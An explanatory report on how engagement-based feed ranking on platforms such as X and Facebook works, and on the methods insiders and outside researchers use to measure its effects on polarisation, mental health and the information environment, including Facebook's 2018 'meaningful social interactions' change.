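# Measuring the societal harms of engagement-optimised platforms, from inside and outside the companies

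## What engagement ranking optimises and which harms are in question

Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X hold far more posts than anyone could read, so each company uses software to choose which posts a user sees and in what order. Most use engagement-optimised ranking, which puts first the posts that the user is most likely to click, react to, comment on, share or keep watching. Critics blame this practice for political hostility, poor mental health (especially among teenagers) and the spread of false or shoddy information. The companies have studied these effects on their own products, and academics, auditors, regulators and courts have studied them from outside. Insiders and outsiders work with very different data, which is one reason their findings are hard to reconcile.

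Companies rank by engagement largely because they can measure it immediately. When a user opens an app, nobody can tell which post will leave that user more satisfied a year later. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes engagement as a proxy for what a company may want, such as advertising revenue, loyal users or even civic benefits, because only moment-to-moment actions give it feedback on every post. The proxy differs between platforms. YouTube ranks by expected watch time, having dropped click-through rates in 2012 after they filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. Facebook combines likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

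### How a platform scores a post

X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of the process because it has published much of its code. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. In the 2023 version, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, reconstructed, there were about 1,500 of them, roughly half from accounts the user followed. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A machine-learning model, trained on what users did in the past, then estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each remaining post. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code lists fifteen such actions. Most are forms of interest, such as liking, replying or lingering on a post, but four are signs of displeasure: marking a post "not interested", or muting, blocking or reporting. The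 score of a post is then

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is the weight that the company gives to that action. Signs of displeasure carry negative weights. The system sorts the posts by score, with some adjustments, such as a reduction for authors who would otherwise fill the feed.

Li and Gao distinguish this formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that can be checked against data, from its weights, which are the company's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

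An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on that judgement. Suppose a platform is ranking two posts for a user, one with a friend's baby photos and one mocking the supporters of a rival party. Likes and shares keep a weight of 1, and only the weight on comments changes.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | Score if a comment counts 1 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
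| Baby photos | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Mocking post | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

With equal weights the photos come first. Once a comment counts five times as much as a like, the mocking post scores 0.06 + 5 × 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.49 and overtakes them; the order flips at a comment weight of 2. The posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both cases, and no engineer has written a rule in favour of political insults. A penalty can reverse the order again. If the user would hide the photos with probability 0.001 and the mocking post with probability 0.02, a weight of −20 on hiding brings the scores to 0.29 and 0.09. (Real probabilities are much lower. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms. Dividing every probability by the same number would leave the order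 unchanged.)

Real weights can be more lopsided than these. According to Li and Gao, X's 2023 formula gave a reply 13.5 points, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Such figures go out of date quickly. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, the penalty for "not interested" grew from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. Facebook's 2018 move to "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of the same kind, is the best-known case of a company changing what it rewards.

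The order of posts in a feed matters because people stop scrolling before they have seen them all. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which studied a feed of academic papers on Bluesky, a smaller network, found that a post's position strongly affected how often users liked or reposted it.

A comment is also a poor sign of approval. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values and compared their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they chose, with their algorithmic "For You" feed. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into "For You". The researchers' explanation is that people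 reply to what angers them and the ranking counts the reply as interest.

A heavy weight on comments does not necessarily make every harm worse. Li and Gao compared posts on X from the 2024 US election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the replies, retweets and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sources, against 46.4% on posts linking to high-credibility ones. When they halved the reply weight in a simulation of X's ranking, exposure shifted slightly towards the low-credibility posts. The same weight that ranks the insult in the table higher may therefore rank a dubious news link lower, so a claim that a weight is harmful needs to specify the harm.

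### The three outcomes and how researchers measure them

*Affective polarisation* is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. It differs from disagreement over policy, since two people can want the same tax rate and still detest each other's parties. Surveys usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Some surveys also ask about trust, or how respondents would feel if their child married a supporter of the other side.

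*Mental health* covers symptoms of depression and anxiety and, more loosely, loneliness, body image and satisfaction with life. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. On the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire for depression, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms in the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. Many experiments use shorter measures, sometimes a single question about happiness. Researchers studying whole populations can also use diagnoses or hospital admissions for self-harm. These records do not depend on a respondent's mood that day, but they miss everybody who never sought care.

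The *shared information environment* is the vaguest of the three. It means what a population sees, knows and believes about public affairs, and how much of this its members have in common. No single scale captures it, so researchers measure parts of it, such as the share of views that go to untrustworthy sources, scores on news quizzes, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, or the overlap between what different groups read. Platforms often report *prevalence*, the share of all content views that go to content breaking their rules.

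Many studies rate the source of a post rather than its claims, because nobody has checked the claims when the post appears. Li and Gao designed a scoring rule that moved posts from low-credibility sources down the feed, and tested it on 400 posts whose claims a language model had rated. The rule did not push misleading claims down any further than other claims. A check against X's crowd-written fact-checking notes gave a similar result. A company could therefore reduce the reach of unreliable sources without reducing the reach of false claims.

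### A/B tests and effect sizes

Heavy users of a platform may be unhappier than light users because of the platform, or they may have turned to it because they were unhappy. An *A/B test* avoids this problem. The company randomly assigns each user one of two versions of the product, then compares the two groups' averages. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the version.

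Outcomes come in different units, so researchers often convert effects into *standard deviations* (SD), the typical spread of an outcome between people:

effect size = (average with the change − average without it) ÷ SD

Suppose thermometer gaps have an SD of 25 points, and people with an altered feed end up with an average gap of 42.5 while the comparison group averages 45. The effect is −2.5 points, or −0.1 SD. By a common convention, even 0.2 SD is a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of −0.1 SD moves the average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th.

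Small effects can still matter when they reach many people. If 10% of users score above a cut-off for probable depression and everyone's score worsens by 0.1 SD, the share above the cut-off rises to nearly 12%, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Among 100 million users, that is almost 1.9 million more people. Small effects also require large samples to detect. An experimenter needs about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD at the usual 5% significance level, and about 39,000 per group for 0.02 SD. A large platform can easily assign that many users to a test, but a university team that has to recruit and pay its participants rarely can. When a modest study reports no effect, the most likely explanation may be that its sample was too small to detect an effect of the size in question.

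### What insiders and outsiders can each do

*Internal measurement* is research or monitoring that a platform does on its own product, using its own data and controlling what gets published. *External measurement* is done by people the platform does not employ, with or without its cooperation.

The company has most of the advantages in measuring harm. It can randomise the ranking, log every post shown on a user's screen and follow the same accounts for years. It also decides whether anyone else learns the results. In 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which major platform companies had examined the effects of their own algorithms.

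Outsiders usually lack all of this, and published code only partly makes up for it. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced each decision in the platform's 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code, backwards from the finished feed. They hit 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since released more, including the weights, according to a TechCrunch report carried by Slashdot.

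But even complete code would not show its effects. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan explains in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that nobody could infer from this how much further those posts travelled, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then responds to them. Only Twitter could know, if it had run an A/B test.

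Outsiders therefore have to improvise by paying people to leave a platform for a few weeks, writing browser extensions that alter a feed, or setting up accounts to record what the platform recommends. They have a smaller stake in the answer, since a professor's salary does not depend on advertising revenue. But they have interests too: journals and newspapers favour striking results, and a team that needs a company's data has a reason to stay on good terms with it. If a company's own staff find harm using a sound method, the result deserves particular weight because it goes against their employer's interest. A company's announcement that it found no harm deserves less weight until someone else can check the data and see which other studies it kept back.

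### Four questions that need different evidence

Public argument about platforms tends to conflate four claims: that a platform hosts harmful content, that people are exposed to it, that exposure changes them, and that ranking is the cause.

The existence of harmful content on a platform is the easiest to establish. A researcher can do it in an afternoon by searching, but a service with billions of posts will nearly always contain some, so finding it establishes very little.

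Measuring exposure requires counts of views, which the company has and outsiders mostly have to estimate. Averages can mislead. Suppose prevalence is 0.1% and the typical user views 300 posts a day. If the views of bad posts are spread evenly, each user sees about two bad posts a week. If they all fall on 1% of users, each of those users sees 30 a day.

It is harder to establish whether exposure changes people, because someone whose feed is full of political abuse may have been hostile to begin with. Experiments help, but *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that in experiments, changes to a platform alter what people see fairly consistently, while the effects on attitudes such as polarisation are weak or contradictory. The study of X users' values by Epstein and colleagues measured what the feed contained,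 so it doesn't show how the posts affected their readers.

To attribute a harm to ranking, researchers have to compare it with another way of ordering the same feed, because users' choices of whom to follow and creators' choices of what to post also shape what people see. Narayanan warns against treating "people are negative" and "the algorithm rewards negativity" as rival explanations when each reinforces the other. The measured effect also depends on which alternative researchers choose. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that, in experiments academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the usual algorithmic feed showed people more uncivil content than a chronological feed did, but less content from untrustworthy sources.

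Suppose, as an invented example, that a user sees 14 hostile posts a day under engagement ranking and would see 10 in a chronological feed, and that each hostile post per day widens the thermometer gap by 0.01 SD. Hostile posts then account for 0.14 SD of that user's polarisation, and ranking accounts for 0.04 SD. A critic could quote the first figure and a company the second, and both would be right because the figures measure different effects. The calculation assumes that people respond only to their own feeds, which is doubtful on a network where friends pass on what they saw in their ranked feeds.

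## Why harm to a society is hard to measure one user at a time

A researcher who switches one user to a chronological feed changes only part of what reaches that user, because friends may still pass on what they saw in their own ranked feeds. Statisticians call this *interference*, meaning that one person's outcome depends on what other people are exposed to. Most experiments on social media randomise individuals, but the public mostly worries about what happens when nearly everybody uses the same platforms.

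A simple model shows how far apart the two can be. Let a person's hostility towards the other party, measured in SD, be

y = a·x + b·X

where x is 1 if the person uses the platform and 0 if not, and X is the share of other people who use it. Suppose that a = 0.02, b = 0.10 and everyone is a user. Each person's hostility is then 0.12 SD higher than it would be without the platform. Now researchers recruit volunteers from across the country and ask half of them to leave. The leavers shed the 0.02 but keep the 0.10, because their friends and colleagues are still online. The stayers keep both. Comparing the groups gives 0.02, and recruiting more volunteers would not bring the answer any closer to 0.12, since b adds the same amount to both groups and cancels out.

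Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, defines the two quantities formally. Write Yᵢ(own, others) for person i's outcome, with 1 for "encouraged to quit" and 0 for "not encouraged". Then

local effect = average of Yᵢ(1, 0) − Yᵢ(0, 0)

global effect = average of Yᵢ(1, 1) − Yᵢ(0, 0)

Published trials mostly estimate something close to the local effect, but the claim that social media has damaged a generation's mental health is about the global effect.

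Felton describes several ways in which other people's use could still affect a teenager who has quit. Friends may show posts to her on their phones. If the platform has made them anxious, she may become anxious too. They may also meet in person less often, which leaves her isolated, and news outlets may publish more alarming stories because those are widely shared online. Other effects could be beneficial, such as the pressure that widespread use puts on companies to remove harmful content, so b need not be harmful or even large.

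Effects that spread from one user to others have been large in at least one case. In a US-wide experiment, Facebook let users tell their friends that they had voted and showed users how many others had voted. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that this produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. An analysis of direct effects alone would have missed 82% of the total. That ratio probably doesn't apply to depression or polarisation, because Facebook designed the message to be seen by friends.

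### When people would rather everyone left

In the model above, quitting alone helps a little. But where friends organise their social lives on a platform, someone who quits alone may be worse off, even if everyone would gain by quitting together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for this pattern among more than 1,000 US college students. They define a *product market trap* as a product that people use because others do, though they would prefer it not to exist.

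The economists asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students they might get a randomly drawn offer, but only if their answers implied they would accept it. The economists then asked how this amount would change if other students deactivated too. The table gives the averages for current users.

| What the student is asked to value | TikTok | Instagram |
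|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone while other students stay | Needs to be paid $55 | Needs to be paid $47 |
| Leaving when all other participating students have been asked to leave | Needs to be paid $39 | Needs to be paid $37 |
| All participating students leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user values the app at $55 if they would be the only one without it, and at minus $24 if all participating students on their campus would be off it too. The difference implies that being left out costs that user about $79. An ordinary deactivation experiment reproduces only the first situation. Its participants lose the platform and are left out at the same time, so researchers might find that quitting brings no benefit, or even a loss, when a collective exit would bring a gain.

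Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the exercise with navigation apps, where nobody fears being left out, and students placed a large positive value on the apps' existence. This suggests that their negative valuations of TikTok and Instagram didn't simply come from disliking technology companies or misreading an odd question. The sample is a more serious limitation. Only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Respondents also put the chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would go ahead at only about 45%, though those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even more negatively.

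The number of students trapped on each platform is less certain. By the money measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users attached a negative value to the platform's existence. The order reversed when the economists asked students directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, with 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users saying yes, according to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same team. Both measures also record only preferences, and a student might pay to be rid of Instagram without being depressed by it.

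### Small averages and uneven harm

Individual trials have trouble even with the direct effects they are designed to measure, because these tend to be small. At the same 80% chance and 5% significance level as before, the number of people needed in each group to detect an effect of d SD is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

so an effect of 0.05 SD requires about 6,300 people per group. Real estimates can be about this small: Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, found that six weeks off Facebook before the 2020 US election improved people's emotional state by 0.060 SD.

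Like the shift in depression scores described earlier, a shift of 0.05 SD still matters across a large population. If 5% of people score above the threshold for a serious problem, and we again assume a bell curve, the shift raises that share to about 5.5%, which is about 540,000 more people per 100 million. The gap between local and global effects also looks bigger when counted in people. The 0.02 SD shift in the individual trial above adds about 210,000 people per 100 million, while the full 0.12 SD adds nearly 1.4 million.

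This arithmetic assumes that everyone is affected equally. The average would also be 0.05 SD if 95% of people were unaffected and a random 5% got worse by a full standard deviation. About 26% of that 5% would then be above the threshold, and the total number of people above it would rise by 1.05 million per 100 million, almost twice the increase from an even shift with the same average effect.

Exposure to some kinds of content is in fact extremely uneven. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, collected the evidence:

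- During and just after the 2016 US presidential campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites.
- In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels.
- Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019.

By the Twitter figure, someone in the top 1% saw about 400 times as many dubious links as the average person in the other 99%. Budak and colleagues conclude that public debate exaggerates how much misinformation and extremism typical users see, and that regulators and companies should concentrate on the tails of the distribution, where they think the risk of real-world harm is greatest. Their conclusion is a reason to doubt claims of mass persuasion, but it also implies that a low average could hide serious harm involving a small number of users.

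However, heavy exposure doesn't establish heavy harm. Many of these users already held extreme views and sought out the content, so it may have changed them less than it would have changed a newcomer. But a small group can also harm people outside it, for example by harassing them.

Researchers can learn little from a typical trial about harm concentrated in a small group of users. If 1% of users are at risk, an experiment with 1,000 people in each arm will include about ten of them per arm, enough to reliably detect only a very large effect of about 1.3 standard deviations. Researchers can deliberately recruit heavy users, but they need to know beforehand what makes someone vulnerable. Searching existing data for vulnerable people is not an easy alternative. Johannes, Masur and colleagues argue in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*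 that studies of how individuals vary around the average have been less informative than they could be.

### Weeks of abstinence after years of use

Most deactivation trials are also short, usually one to three weeks according to Felton, and newer ones are not necessarily longer. During 2026, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) is running a trial in 23 countries in which people cut their social media time for two weeks, with more than 8,000 participants planned.

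To learn what Instagram has done to a 16-year-old who joined at 14, researchers would need to compare two years of use with no use at all. A trial in which she quits for three weeks instead compares two years and three weeks of use with two years of use followed by three weeks off. If she has learnt to compare herself with influencers, she may keep doing so after she deletes the app.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this *hysteresis*, meaning that the state of a system depends on its history, so removing a cause may not undo its effect. They compare it to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users' fluency would barely drop, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing.

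Suppose, as an invented example, that years of use have lowered a group's wellbeing by 0.30 SD, and that half of any such damage heals in a year away from the platform. Three weeks away would then recover about 4% of the loss, or 0.012 SD. An experiment would need more than 100,000 people per group to detect that.

A three-week trial can also overstate the lasting benefit of a break if people enjoy the novelty and then return to their usual mood. Withdrawal could have the opposite effect at first, just as smokers who quit are irritable for the first two weeks, long before their health improves. Some direct evidence also suggests that switching a feature off does not simply reverse the effect of switching it on. In an experiment on X that Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss, moving people from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one affected their political attitudes, but moving habitual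 users of the algorithmic feed to a chronological one had no detectable effect.

### What trials can and cannot rule out

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think these problems all arise because a social media platform is a *complex system*, one in which interactions between the parts produce outcomes that nobody could work out by studying each part alone. Polarisation is a relation between groups, and they think researchers cannot assume that its growth over a decade equals the sum of many small changes in isolated people.

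Feedback makes these harms harder to measure. A recommendation system learns what a user likes, its recommendations change the user's tastes, and it then learns the new tastes. Creators also respond to what the system promotes. Altering the feeds of a few thousand readers doesn't change which posts benefit a politician or an influencer, but altering everyone's feed does. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study that found a 23% rise in incivility among US politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. An experiment on readers would miss that effect because treated and untreated readers follow the same politicians.

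They conclude that many of the near-zero effects in the literature may come from trials that are biased towards zero, and that experiments on individuals should not automatically outrank observational evidence. They criticise the academic studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election on these grounds. They also criticise the review by Budak and colleagues for treating experiments as evidence that social media does not cause polarisation. But Budak and colleagues claim only that they know of no compelling evidence for the sweeping harms critics allege, and that much of the research designed to identify causes does not support those allegations. The disagreement is therefore partly about which side has the burden of proof.

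The critique is right about what the trials leave out, but a good trial still limits how large the direct effect can be. Suppose the estimate is 0.02 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.05. A direct effect much above 0.05 SD is then hard to defend for the people studied over that period. Someone who believes that the platform has moved society by 0.12 SD has to attribute at least 0.07 SD to other people's use or to slower processes. They also need separate evidence for those effects, because the possibility that a trial missed them doesn't show that they exist.

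Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect trials to underestimate the effect as a general rule, but accept that trials can also overestimate it. They agree with Felton that individual trials answer a question many people have, which is whether to quit when everybody else is staying. The individual estimate may be more useful to a parent deciding about one child, but a government considering an age limit needs the global effect.

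Felton makes the argument testable by predicting that, if scale matters, studies of whole groups should find larger effects than comparable studies of individuals. If well-run group studies kept finding the same small effects, the case for a large hidden b would be considerably weaker.

### Designs that reach whole groups

The most direct test is to randomise groups, such as schools or towns, rather than people. A two-stage version can estimate a and b separately. Suppose researchers ask 80% of pupils to leave a platform in some schools and 20% in others, choosing both the schools and the pupils at random, and that everyone complies. With the values used above, pupils who remain on the platform score 0.04 in the schools where 80% left and 0.10 in the schools where 20% left. Those pupils differ only in how many classmates use the platform, so the gap of 0.06 is b times the 60-percentage-point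 difference in use. Within any one school, the gap between pupils who stay and pupils who leave is a.

Group trials need more participants to detect a given effect, because pupils at the same school resemble one another and each extra pupil adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between schools. With 500 pupils per school and ρ = 0.02, the multiplier is about 11. To detect the global effect of 0.12 SD, researchers would need about 12,000 pupils, or 24 schools, in each arm. That is a large study, but smaller than the individual trial needed to detect a direct effect of 0.02 SD, which takes about 39,000 people per arm. If critics are right that most of the harm comes through other people, a trial large enough to detect it is feasible.

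The main obstacle is getting whole groups to comply. If only a third of pupils left the platform, the average effect would shrink to 0.04 SD and the trial would need nine times as many schools, about 215 per arm.

Low compliance has already been a problem in one trial. SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) ("The Effect of Social Media on Mental Health") describes a study that the Indonesian research firm ran with Princeton University, which recruited 1,502 adult social media users in 30 provincial capitals. They asked 399 people to quit social media on their own for a month and 701 to quit together with willing adults in their household, while 402 carried on as usual. SMRC concludes that quitting restored users' mental health. Felton sees suggestive evidence that each person benefits more when people quit together, but notes that only about 33% of the other household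 members complied.

The Indonesian result is encouraging for the critics but settles little. After dropouts, the two quitting groups had 366 and 660 members. That gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between them, before any gain in precision from adjusting for starting scores. A household is also a small part of most people's social world, and the trial excluded anyone under 18.

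Platforms could do much better, because they know who is connected to whom. In *graph-cluster randomisation*, a company divides its users into closely connected clusters and gives everyone in a cluster the same version of the product, so that most of a user's friends see the same version. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that companies developed such methods to test their own features, yet the joint studies with academics on societal effects randomised individuals. Outside researchers have to use existing groups, and some have already run experiments on whole Reddit communities and on municipalities.

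When researchers can't randomise groups, they can sometimes use a *staggered rollout*, in which a product or a law reaches some places before others. Suppose symptoms of depression rise by 0.15 SD at colleges that have just gained access to a platform and by 0.05 SD at colleges still waiting for it. The difference, 0.10 SD, is the estimated effect. Economists have studied Facebook's gradual spread across US colleges in this way. Such a study measures the effect of joining rather than quitting, including the influence of classmates. Its weakness is that it assumes both sets of colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Anything that reaches both sets, such as a change in the national news, also cancels out, just as b does in an individual trial.

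School phone bans and national age limits offer similar comparisons, but they are imperfect tests of a world without social media. Pupils can still go online after school, and, as Felton notes, a ban for children under 16 would leave them among older teenagers who still use the platforms.

Researchers can use simulation to estimate how an effect found in a small trial would change a whole network. They build a model of how posts spread, fit it to real data and add the effect from the trial. X's crowd-written fact-checking notes had a large effect on readers in trials, but a model fitted to data from the 2020 US election predicted that they would barely change overall exposure to misinformation, because influential accounts spread so much of it before a note appears and many posts never get one. Researchers who later examined the rollout found that the notes appeared too slowly to significantly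 reduce engagement with misinformation.

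## Platforms' own metrics and product experiments

Platforms run randomised experiments mainly to decide which product changes to launch. Much of what they know about harm also comes from these experiments, so platforms can easily miss a harm that nobody chose to measure.

### How a company decides to launch a change

When engineers want the feed to give more weight to comments, they normally start with an A/B test, giving the new ranking to a small share of users. They choose a target metric to improve, such as comments per user, and *guardrail metrics* that the change must not worsen, such as daily visits, revenue or complaints about spam. After a week or two they take the results to a launch review, where managers decide whether to release the change, alter it or drop it. If the target has gone up but a guardrail has gone down, the managers have to weigh the gain against the loss.

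Platforms' metrics often conflict. In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely switched off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users, about a million people at the time. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that engagement dropped and people hid 50% more posts, but Facebook made more money from those users. A team measuring only revenue might therefore have decided to remove the ranking algorithm.

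Two weeks is too short to see many effects, so companies often keep a random group of users, called a *holdout*, on the old version for months or years. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, explains that teams often have 6- to 12-month goals that managers check against a holdout. This gives those teams a reason to reject a change that raises clicks at first but drives users away months later.

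Long experiments can give the opposite result to short ones. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that push down clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. In both cases, a two-week test would have suggested that favouring higher-quality content was bad for business.

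### What the tests can and cannot register

Launch tests are good at detecting quick changes in what individual users see and do on the platform. A paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and co-written by Google researchers and a former head of safety at Twitter explains why companies favour measuring these changes. Software can count clicks, shares and viewing time for everyone, and teams can build those counts into automated tests and executives' dashboards. Researchers rarely track what people go on to do off the platform. The paper cites a review of 223 studies of countermeasures to misinformation, and only one study tried to link the countermeasure to later behaviour in the real world.

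These tests can detect some harms. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users were likely to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Companies can also survey the people in a test, as Meta does regularly about bad experiences. In 2020, Instagram found that users who had received recent changes reported less severe bullying than a holdout group, which had not received them, though bullying was no less common. One platform at the workshop said that "a narrow scope works", explaining that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but quite difficult to raise their general well-being.

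Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move well-being, polarisation and other broad outcomes by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. They warn against reading this as evidence that platforms have no effect on society, partly because publishers respond to ranking in ways that experiments on individual users do not capture. A long holdout does not solve this problem, because the people in it still read posts written for everyone else's feed.

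Ranking can also change social norms among users. In a 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee argued that ranking had made users less selective about adding friends. Once software hides an acquaintance's dull posts, users lose nothing by adding that acquaintance, and they become less willing to share personal news with the larger group of friends that results. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that colleagues disagreed in the comments. The argument is plausible, but an ordinary A/B test could hardly settle it, since both groups would belong to the same network of friends and be affected by the same norms.

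### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The best-documented launch is Facebook's move to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), mostly because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal documents in 2021. During 2017 users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and they had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. The company feared they would eventually leave. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) quotes a data scientist who later admitted that teams "never really figured out why metrics declined".

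In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He said research had shown that such interaction was better for well-being, and that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. The internal documents make the same argument about well-being, but they also show that the company wanted to reverse the decline in engagement.

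Staff put together the first version of the new metric in just over a month. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts their authors would write in response. The result was a points system:

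| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 (Metz); 5 or, if "significant", 30 (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it had at least five "tokens", which are roughly words. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. This favoured friends, but kind and abusive comments scored the same. A stranger's five-word insult scored 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes before any multiplier. Many users had said in the survey that they placed little value on having their posts reshared, but a reshare with a few words added was still worth 30 points.

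Facebook says it ran three tests with different strengths of the metric before launch. Judged by the company's usual measures, the change succeeded. The fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. (The accounts differ on time: Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, while Metz cites an internal note saying that time spent viewing the News Feed rose.)

Later in 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users of the new ranking with a group kept off it for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equal in size, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 SD. The result doesn't support Zuckerberg's public reason for the change, but it is also evidence against a large direct harm to the average user.

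Facebook reacted quickly when the MSI change threatened growth. In April 2018 analysts found that it was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries where it would mix more video into the feed.

The warnings about outrage came largely from outside the launch tests. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so it had a motive to complain. But in November a Facebook researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and domains got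 more clicks when their comments were more negative. This correlation doesn't establish that the new ranking caused the negativity, but it does suggest that publishers had a financial reason to provoke people.

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement and described themselves as trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. The researchers had heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

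Politicians have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks, and nobody seems to have counted the Polish party's posts. Still, parties in several countries gave similar accounts, and in doing so admitted to conduct that reflected badly on them. If their account is right, A/B tests on readers miss this harm, and Facebook learned of it by asking the people who wrote the posts.

Outsiders had even less evidence. Constella Intelligence, a risk consultancy, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose by 43% over 15 months, but those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence. An academic study of US party groups, described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, found a shift towards Republicans near the end of 2018, but the researchers said they could not determine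 the cause without access to the algorithm.

### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Facebook's data scientists were particularly suspicious of reshares because they had found that misinformation, "toxicity" and violent content were unusually common among them. In April 2019 one proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. Others later focused on a ranking term called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in the feed if the algorithm expected it to collect comments and shares as it passed from user to user. Early tests showed that weakening this term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

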